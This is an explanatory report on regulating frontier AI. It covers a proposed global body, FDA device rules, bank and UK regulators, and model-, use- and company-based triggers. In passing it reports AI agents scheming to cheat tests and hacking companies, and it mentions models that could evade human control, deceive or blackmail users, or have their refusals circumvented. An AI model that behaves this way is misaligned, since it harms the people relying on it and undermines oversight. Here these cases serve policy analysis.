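# A global regulator for building frontier AI, and sector regulators such as the FDA for its use

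## What does it mean to regulate the creation of AI separately from its use?

One proposal for governing artificial intelligence divides the work between two kinds of regulator. A new international organisation, the global body, would oversee the creation of the most capable AI models. Sector regulators, which are agencies with legal authority over one field, would continue to oversee the use of AI in their fields, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does in medicine. Creation means training, testing and internally running a model, up to the decision to release it. Use means applying a model to a particular purpose, such as reading X-rays or approving loans.

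The distinction between regulating the creation of AI and regulating its use hardly mattered for older software. A company that wrote a program to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays built it only for that job, and a medical regulator could examine the whole program. The distinction matters more for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, because they can do many kinds of task and other companies build them into many products. Much of the literature therefore calls them foundation models. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build directly on them.

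### From the training run to the hospital ward

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, and a year later a hospital's pathology department is using it. The company is the developer, or "creator" in this debate. It gathers enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, and its computers adjust the model's internal numbers until the model has picked up the patterns in that material. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's *Global AI Governance* conservatively estimates that developing a model as capable as GPT-4 costs around a hundred million dollars, so only a few companies can afford it. The developer may not have pathology in mind at this stage. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that the datasets are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them.

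The developer then tests the model and may run it inside the company. All of this still counts as creation, although the model can already do damage. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published in September, describes AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. A model under test has no patients or customers, so a sector regulator has no product to examine.

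In the United States, federal involvement at this point is voluntary for developers. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, they may give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before the planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order is expressly not intended to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted.

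The last step in creating a model is deciding how to release it. The developer may sell access to the model over the internet or publish it for anyone to download.

An integrator (the FDA's term is "application developer") then builds a product on a model someone else trained. The integrator might train the model further on biopsy images (fine-tuning) or connect it to a database of medical records. It also gives the model a medical purpose, which matters more for the law. The FDA noted that foundation models are typically not made for an individual product and that their developers do not generally intend them as medical devices. In the FDA's example, the same foundation model could be used in both a tool that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report.

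The integrator may know little about the model it has bought. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many of these devices are built on other companies' models, with limited transparency about training data or architecture. MedTech Dive adds that this could leave both the device maker and the FDA unable to tell how the underlying model works.

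The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product in its work. It decides which samples go through the tool and whether a pathologist checks every result. The patient bears the consequences of a missed tumour and may never have used the tool.

In practice, one organisation can have more than one role. Academic medical centres that build AI tools and use them on their own patients are both integrators and deployers. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write a separate framework for these centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A company's legal role can also change with how it uses a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer that uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose such as medical diagnosis can become a "provider", with much heavier duties.

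This is also why the word "user" is confusing. It ordinarily means the person at the keyboard, but in the debate over creators and users it usually means the integrator or the deployer, because these organisations choose a purpose for the model and a regulator can hold them to account. Hacker and colleagues use "deployers" for companies that adapt a model to a specific purpose, which covers much of what integrators do. Rules for "users" in this sense exist largely to protect the patient and seldom place duties on her.

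### What to regulate, and at what level

The proposal for a global body involves two choices that people easily confuse. One is whether to regulate the creation of AI or its use, and the other is whether to regulate nationally or internationally. Each combination has a real or proposed example.

| | Within one country | Across countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Creation** | California's SB 53, which obliges developers of frontier AI to disclose what their models can do | *Proposed:* the institution that 22 leaders asked UN member states to explore in September 2026 |
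| **Use** | The FDA's oversight of medical devices that contain generative AI | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical diagnosis |

A country can regulate the creation of AI by itself, and parts of the United States do. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both laws are fairly weak because, as Just Security noted, they require disclosure but give regulators no power to halt a model's deployment.

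The federal government may still replace the state laws with its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a frontier developer's proposal to write the state laws into federal law and then bar the states from acting separately. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later drafted a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks and undergo regular outside review. The government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would regulate the creation of AI without an international body.

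International rules can also govern use. The AI Act applies across the EU's member states, and its high-risk provisions depend on a system's purpose. The Act also sets duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, including adversarial testing and incident reports, so only part of it belongs in the bottom row. Weapons treaties are a more global example. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as measures against specific downstream harms. A ban on making nerve agents applies whether or not the chemist had help from an AI model, and it places no duty on the company that trained the model.

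International regulation of AI's creation is the least developed of the four combinations. Twenty-two leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution for this purpose in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published on 21 September. The institution could set standards, enable verification (outside checks that a state or company keeps to the rules) and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not create an agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it. It also does not specifically address sector regulators, so it covers at most half of the proposed division of labour.

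Whether a rule covers the creation of AI or its use can affect which level of government should set it. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". States would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws to protect children and consumers, and they would decide how their own agencies use AI. The proposal for a global body divides responsibility in much the same way. It moves control over creation up a level because the effects cross borders, and leaves much of the control over use at lower levels. The White House proposes only national control over creation, and its stated aim is American dominance in AI. Supporters of a global body think the reasoning about borders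 also applies between countries, because the German or Kenyan government, roughly like an American state, is exposed to models that companies outside its territory build.

### The FDA as regulator, and the FDA as a model for a new agency

The FDA comes up constantly in this debate, in two senses that have little to do with each other.

The FDA already regulates AI products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, and it is still working out how to handle those that contain generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. On 18 August 2026 it issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The page introducing the paper stresses that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. One idea in the paper concerns a file of information about the model underlying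 a device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the maker of each device would still have to demonstrate that the device is safe and effective. The FDA would therefore judge a product such as a biopsy tool without licensing the general-purpose model it is built on.

In the other sense, "an FDA for AI" is an analogy. A different agency would treat AI the way the FDA treats new drugs, so a company couldn't sell its system until it had run the required tests and the regulator had given permission. The AI Now Institute collected a number of these proposals and traces them back to 2017. Andrew Tutt compared opaque algorithms to complex pharmaceuticals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Adam Thierer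 and Neil Chilson, who oppose the idea, called such policies a recipe for technological stagnation.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, also used the analogy in May 2026. He said that officials were studying a process to release new models only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He was describing a method of control and did not suggest that the FDA itself should vet the models. The order that followed in June did not require preclearance.

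Proposals for an "FDA for AI" usually compare AI to drugs, but the real FDA mostly regulates AI as a medical device. The analogy leaves both choices in the table open, since a drug-style approval agency could examine finished applications or frontier models before release, and it could be American or international. Such an agency would not automatically replace existing ones, which already have authority over specific applications. The AI Now Institute lists the relation between the new agency and the old ones among the things its designers would have to settle. Someone can support the FDA's work on medical AI and oppose an FDA for AI, or vice versa.

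### The proposal and its rivals

The case for regulating creation separately is that some dangers arise before a model is put to any use. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, it acquired that ability in training, whether or not a hospital ever buys it. A sector regulator sees the model only as part of a product and has power only over that product. On this view, one competent authority should examine the model before it goes into products, rather than dozens of agencies guessing at its dangers separately. That authority should be international because access to models, and the effects of accidents and misuse, cross borders. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may therefore be ineffective even within a state's own territory, and they expected the geopolitical rewards of AI to tempt governments to regulate too lightly.

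Regulating the use of AI requires different knowledge from regulating its creation. Whether a biopsy tool misses tumours depends on the hospital's scanners, its patients and the habits of its staff, and a medical regulator is better placed to judge these than a body of AI specialists. Even a perfect regime for frontier AI would not make the sector regulators redundant. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Goldberg interviewed Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, who insisted that risks arise both at the frontier and where organisations deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

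The proposal has three main rivals. The first is to regulate only the uses of AI, with laws against harmful applications and none on building models. The second is to regulate creation nationally, with binding rules for developers that each government writes and enforces itself. The third is to create no new body and rely on existing agencies. The White House took this position when it told Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI. These positions can overlap. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would regulate creation nationally and give the work to an existing department, Commerce.

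## How do the FDA and other sector regulators handle AI, and where does their authority end?

In its August discussion paper, the FDA said it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). What the FDA can ask of a company therefore depends on whether the company's product is a device.

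### How software becomes a medical device

The legal definition of a medical device depends on the product's intended purpose. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* explains that a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. A language model that drafts a hospital's newsletter is not a device, but the same model becomes part of one when a company sells it as a way to spot sepsis.

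The FDA judges a product's purpose by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling, so a company cannot settle the matter just by declaring a purpose. The FDA's *Step 1*, a page in its online guide for software makers, lists the possible evidence: what the company says about the product, how it designed it and how it distributes it. The FDA also applies the test to each function separately. In an app that books appointments and checks photographs of moles, only the mole-checking function would be a device.

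Congress has removed several kinds of software from the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps doctors and nurses decide how to care for a patient. This exclusion matters most for AI. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

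- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

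A program that reads X-rays fails the condition about images, even if its output includes a good explanation. A symptom checker for the public also fails, because it does not advise a professional. The condition about checking the basis for the advice poses a problem for language models, because they can produce plausible reasons for an answer that have little to do with how they reached it.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now use "enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means the FDA chooses not to apply its rules to the software, even though the software may legally be a device.

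### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* gives the requirements for each, which in outline are:

| Class | Risk | Usual requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | Mostly none |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) notification |
| III | Highest, such as implants and devices that sustain life | Premarket approval |

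Makers of devices in every class must also register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and label their products properly, unless the FDA exempts them.

In a 510(k), the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The comparison covers the intended use, the technology and, where needed, performance tests. Only some 510(k)s require clinical evidence. Premarket approval is much stricter because the company must provide valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

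A new type of device with no predicate starts in Class III whatever its risk, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, so even a harmless device would face the same requirements as a pacemaker. The De Novo route lets a company ask the FDA to place a new device of low or moderate risk in Class I or II instead. Later products can then use that device as their predicate.

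Nearly all AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list on 5 September 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) had gone through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. A study in the journal *Cureus* found the same share through the end of 2025 (1,376 of 1,430 devices), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. The FDA's long experience with AI is mainly with narrow tools that it could compare with earlier narrow tools, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

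AI products often change after review, but all three routes assess a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay much the same. The FDA handles this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes in advance what it will modify and how it will check the result. The maker of an X-ray tool, for example, might plan to retrain it on new scans every few months and release each version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

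### A triage tool built on another company's model

Suppose a start-up builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model that it accesses over the internet. A patient types in her symptoms, and the tool tells her whether to go to an emergency department, see her doctor this week or stay at home.

The tool is very likely a device. Akin's *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* points out that the exemption for decision software covers only tools for health professionals. Selling the tool to nurses instead might not exempt it. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect device oversight if their software issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. A disclaimer would not help much either. According to Innolitics, the FDA took the view in the discussion paper that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make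 an instruction less directive.

If a suitable predicate exists, the start-up can file a 510(k). Otherwise it would probably need a De Novo request. The FDA could want to know how often the tool tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home, and how often it sends someone with a cold to hospital, since it counts errors in both directions as harm. Its powers over the two companies are very different:

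| | The start-up | The developer of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Must show the FDA that the finished tool works | Submits nothing |
| Details of the model | Can pass on whatever the developer has disclosed | May file them confidentially with the FDA if it wishes |
| Security | Must keep the tool secure and plan for new vulnerabilities | Has only the duties in its contract with the start-up |
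| After sale | Must report harm to patients and account for changes to the tool | Can change or withdraw the model without asking the FDA |

The definition of a device does include a "component part", so Congress did not put suppliers entirely out of reach, but the developer escapes these duties because it has not given its model a medical purpose. (A developer that sold its own triage tool would be in the start-up's position.)

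If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the start-up may not notice. The tool would still give fluent answers, but it might be slightly more reassuring about chest pain. In its discussion paper, the FDA asked for ideas on how device makers could detect such updates, and suggested contracts and technical controls. In 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, had asked the agency whether running a performance test every night would be enough.

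Once the start-up knows about the update, it has to work out whether its tool is still the one the FDA cleared. A change control plan helps only if the start-up foresaw this kind of change, which is hard when another company decides what changes and when. The options the FDA is considering range from having the maker record the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

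Prior authorisation works only if the start-up can keep using the old version while it waits, which it can't do if the developer has switched that version off. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) tells investors to check whether a provider can discontinue a model, restrict its use in health care or cut off access. If any of these happened, the start-up might have to withdraw its tool until it had tested a replacement. Under the device rules, the FDA can't make the developer keep the old model running.

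A flaw in a new version of an AI model could reach every medical product built on that model on the same day, and the FDA would have to deal with the makers one by one.

### The FDA's position on generative AI devices

In September 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, pointing to a product from UpDoc that includes a language model and that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. The dispute may be about what counts as a generative AI device. Innolitics itself says that UpDoc's product converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol.

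The FDA has been moving slowly on generative AI. In November 2025 its outside advisers discussed a hypothetical generative AI device for mental health, including whether people with major depression should be able to get it without a prescription. According to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*, one participant wanted regular reports on any patient he prescribed such a device to, as he would expect from a therapist. In March 2026 the agency gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not authorise sale. It has also let some companies with generative AI products join a pilot in which they collect data from real patients without prior authorisation.

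The August discussion paper, the FDA's most detailed account of its thinking so far, rates a product's risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. A heart-risk score is low on the first scale, and software that starts treatment by itself is at the top. The FDA would then have the maker test the software roughly as doctors are tested. The maker would first run it through a large set of benchmark cases to check things like clinical knowledge, whether it recognises an emergency and whether it defers to a clinician when it should. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the software alongside real care without letting its answers affect patients.

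The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures a single frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The argument is reasonable, though the firm's clients would save money. It also depends on good monitoring, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be.

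The FDA had received hundreds of comments by November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), liked the two scales but thought the FDA had given too little help in placing a product on them. It wanted the agency to decide first whether a function is a device. It also objected to treating tools as riskier merely because patients use them. The FDA argues that patients are less able than doctors to recognise a bad answer.

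Binding FDA expectations may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance took years more. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are meanwhile keeping to administrative tools that fall outside the device rules, because nobody wants to be "the guinea pig".

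### Chatbots that claim no medical purpose

Far more people ask general chatbots health questions than will ever use the start-up's triage tool, and the FDA has mostly left these chatbots alone. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, explained why in a January 2026 interview. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes him as saying "we're not going to outrun that lion" about software that simply provides information, like ChatGPT or Google. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that he made an exception for companies that claim their product is medical grade.

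These remarks are not law, and Makary has since left office. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, has clarified that some policies Makary announced in medical journals were never official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. But those policies were about other kinds of treatment, and there is no sign the FDA has begun to pursue general chatbots.

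Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the FDA could regulate health chatbots as medical devices. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argued that mental health chatbots clearly fall outside the definition of a device, because they offer general coping skills and do not claim to treat any condition. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that draws on health records uploaded by users, as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argued that this is not enough to escape regulation.

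The Petrie-Flom Center has the stronger argument about the legal test, since the FDA's own guide treats design and distribution as evidence of intent. A chatbot that invites people to upload their medical records looks more like a health product than one that answers a question about headaches. But the test does not make every chatbot a device, and Reason's description fits what the FDA does in practice. Akin had found no FDA enforcement against medical chatbots and no specific guidance on them.

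Some states have stepped in using medical licensing and consumer protection law, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a chatbot is a device. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in May 2026, which Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls a landmark enforcement action. Other states restrict therapy chatbots or forbid them to use professional titles.

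Congress limited the FDA's authority to devices, and the FDA limits it further by choosing which possible devices to pursue. A new commissioner could change the second limit without new legislation.

### Bank regulators and the British approach

Banks also use software built on other companies' models, and Congress has given their regulators more authority over suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank contracts out certain services, federal bank regulators may examine the supplier's work as if the bank had done it itself. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the workings secret, and to plan for the vendor withdrawing them. Both pieces of advice would have helped the start-up in the triage example.

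This power depends on the statute and varies even within finance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in 2025 that the regulator of credit unions has no comparable power to examine technology suppliers. It is also unclear how far the bank regulators' power would extend to a company that only sells access to a general-purpose model. Even then, they would be examining a service to banks, and a developer's tests of whether its model can design a pathogen would fall outside their authority, as they do the FDA's.

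The United Kingdom made it national policy to rely on existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked each regulator to apply them in its own field. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would deal with medical AI and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in financial services. The government proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. This approach is attractive because people who already understand hospitals or banks decide what safe AI means there, and the government does not need to define AI in law.

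General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because no single regulator's field covers them. The government acknowledged the difficulty in its 2024 response to the white paper consultation, and accepted that binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models would eventually be necessary. It also set aside £10 million to build regulators' AI skills, which a House of Commons committee thought clearly too little. In finance, a 2023 law lets regulators directly oversee outside suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. A legislature can therefore extend a sector regulator's authority up the supply chain, though the purpose of this law is to keep the financial system running.

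### Staff, legal powers and the case for replacing the FDA

People disagree about whether the FDA has the powers it needs to regulate AI, even within medicine. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the agency identify and report to Congress the changes to its legal powers it would need to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to assess its powers to monitor AI devices after they go on sale. The Congressional Research Service notes that others think the present powers are flexible enough, since the FDA can already exempt types of Class II device from notification. The FDA itself expressly left open whether the ideas in its discussion paper would need new legislation.

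Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that it would create review processes specifically for software, let outside reviewers assess low- and moderate-risk devices, and set up a pilot scheme to improve monitoring. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so someone else would have to take up the bill.

Staffing is a further worry. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would spare device reviewers, but reviewers also depend on colleagues who write policy and run computer systems. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is now considering whether independent organisations could maintain test data and carry out parts of the new competency assessments. That could bring in expertise the agency lacks, but the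 FDA would still need enough experts of its own to judge the quality of the work.

Some critics would go further than reform. The Congressional Research Service mentions suggestions that the law should treat generative AI more like a health care provider than a device, or that other agencies should share the oversight. A more radical proposal is to create a new agency for AI in therapeutics, on the grounds that the FDA is ill suited to regulating AI even in its own field. The FDA's record partly supports this view. The agency built its procedures around products that don't change, it has cleared nearly all AI devices by comparing them with older ones, and it is still asking basic questions about generative AI several years after doctors and patients began using it.

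But most of these faults come from the device statute, which Congress could amend without creating a new agency. A new agency would have to recruit its own clinical reviewers and agree with the FDA on who handles products that combine AI with a drug or an implant. Unless Congress also gave it power over the developers of general-purpose models, it would learn about model updates from the start-up, as the FDA does now.

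## Should the law regulate models, their uses or the companies that make them?

The FDA's authority starts when someone gives software a medical purpose, and by then the model's developer has usually finished its work. A law that applies to the developer earlier needs a different trigger (the fact that brings someone under the rules). The main candidates are the model, the use and the company.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses American bills to illustrate the regulation of models and of uses, then argues for regulating companies instead. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

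| The law regulates | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Training a model above a certain size or cost | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 |
| Uses | Using AI in decisions about things like jobs, loans or insurance | Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered in early 2025 |
| Companies | Spending more than a set amount on developing advanced AI | A 2025 proposal for a threshold of $1 billion a year |

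A law with any of these triggers could be lenient, requiring only an annual report, or strict, requiring a licence.

### The case for regulating models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons to regulate the most capable models directly. Some of them worked for companies that the rules would cover, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others worked for universities and think tanks. They worried about models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control.

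One reason to regulate models themselves is that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone planning them. Developers train language models largely to predict the next fragment of text, and skills such as programming emerge along the way. A developer may discover a dangerous skill only late in testing, or after release, when people find new ways to get more out of the model. A regulator that waits for a company to declare a model's purpose will miss an ability that nobody knew about.

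Released models are also hard to control. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can find ways around the refusals.

The remaining reason is that capabilities spread. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards.

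If these claims are right, the best time to act is before release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set standards for frontier developers, enforce them, and require registration and reports so that regulators could see what was being built. Under the proposed standards, a developer would assess each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. The developer would assess the model again if new abilities were discovered later. For enforcement, they considered options from voluntary certification to licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them.

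They deliberately left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers had a drug-discovery program search for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A rule can address the one foreseeable danger of a program like that, but a general-purpose model has too many possible dangers for this approach.

The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) used the same distinction to argue against the position of companies such as Nvidia and IBM, which wanted each existing agency to oversee AI in its own industry. The centre, an advocacy group, wanted a central regulator that would set stricter requirements for more capable models.

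The weak point of this approach is deciding which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues included any highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities, because the rules have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. They admitted that this definition was too vague for a statute and suggested training computation as a first approximation. That approximation soon looked worse, because in 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

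Testing a model before release also has limits. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that a regulator can't certify how a system will behave with tools that don't exist yet, and called for continuous evaluation instead. Anderljung and colleagues had already asked for monitoring after release, so the objection applies mainly to granting permanent approval after a single test.

### The case for regulating uses

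Opponents of model regulation usually start by arguing that harm depends on how people use a model. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) compared AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but there is no separate legal regime for making hammers. He also pointed to the internet, where lawmakers did not regulate the underlying protocols but held people responsible for what they built with them.

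The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, according to Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thinks it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor. Ng draws on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model. For instance, someone writing an honest product review and someone writing a fake one may type the same request, so developers cannot make the model distinguish between them.

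Perault also argued that the law already covers most of the harm. Fraud, unfair trade practices and civil rights violations are illegal with or without AI. He accepted that prosecutors might need technical training and that agencies might need to share more information, but neither requires rules for developers. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is an example of an existing law that covers AI. It is older than the widespread use of algorithms in medicine, but Tech Policy Press credits it with protecting patient data in AI tools because it governs outcomes rather than particular technologies.

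A 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, as summarised by AI Radar, argued that licences would burden the companies that obey them while others got around them, because released models can be copied at almost no cost. It proposed that a deployer's duties should increase with the risk of what it does with the model.

Anderljung and colleagues started from the same fact about copying and drew the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends on how many organisations can build a dangerous model. While only a few can, a check before release can stop dangerous weights from getting out. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. If hundreds of groups around the world could build such a model, checking those few would achieve much less.

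Some critics also worry about competition. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever misuses it, any more than the developer of a web browser can. If the law made creators liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to create general-purpose models. Howard would instead regulate AI in high-risk areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Perault, whose firm invests in start-ups, made a similar point about small developers. The worry is reasonable, although a law can largely address it by exempting small companies.

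Regulating uses is not necessarily lighter, either. Texas's HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a "material impact" on access to things like jobs, insurance or banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Such a law would affect far more companies than a rule for a handful of developers. This objection does not apply to Perault, who mostly wants governments to enforce existing laws.

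A more serious problem with the hammer analogy is that it always involves a person swinging the hammer. If a model deceives the people using it, they are victims and can hardly be expected to detect a flaw that arose in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan observed that it makes little sense to regulate the users of a system that might blackmail them. If a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, there may be no outside user.

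### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead. Under their sample wording, the rules would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company that spent that much only on AI for reading X-rays would not be covered. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest that a law could count spending on computing power instead, or combine several tests.

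A company over the threshold would have duties covering all its work on frontier AI, not just particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan explained why this matters by comparing banks with drug companies. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the company does later, so the FDA can sensibly judge drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A frontier developer is more like the bank, because it keeps changing its models and runs many of them itself.

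Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A foreign government could steal an important algorithm that a company had guarded badly, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A company could also trade on financial markets using a combination of models, each too small for a model-based rule to cover.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust and combine models, so a duty to report each new one would either apply to trivial changes or miss important ones. The law could instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and separately on any big decision likely to create serious risk. A law that applied only to models that had shown dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Regulating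 the company avoids this problem because whether the law covers a company doesn't depend on what it finds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on what the duties should be. They listed possibilities ranging from disclosure, through independent audits and a chief risk officer, to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

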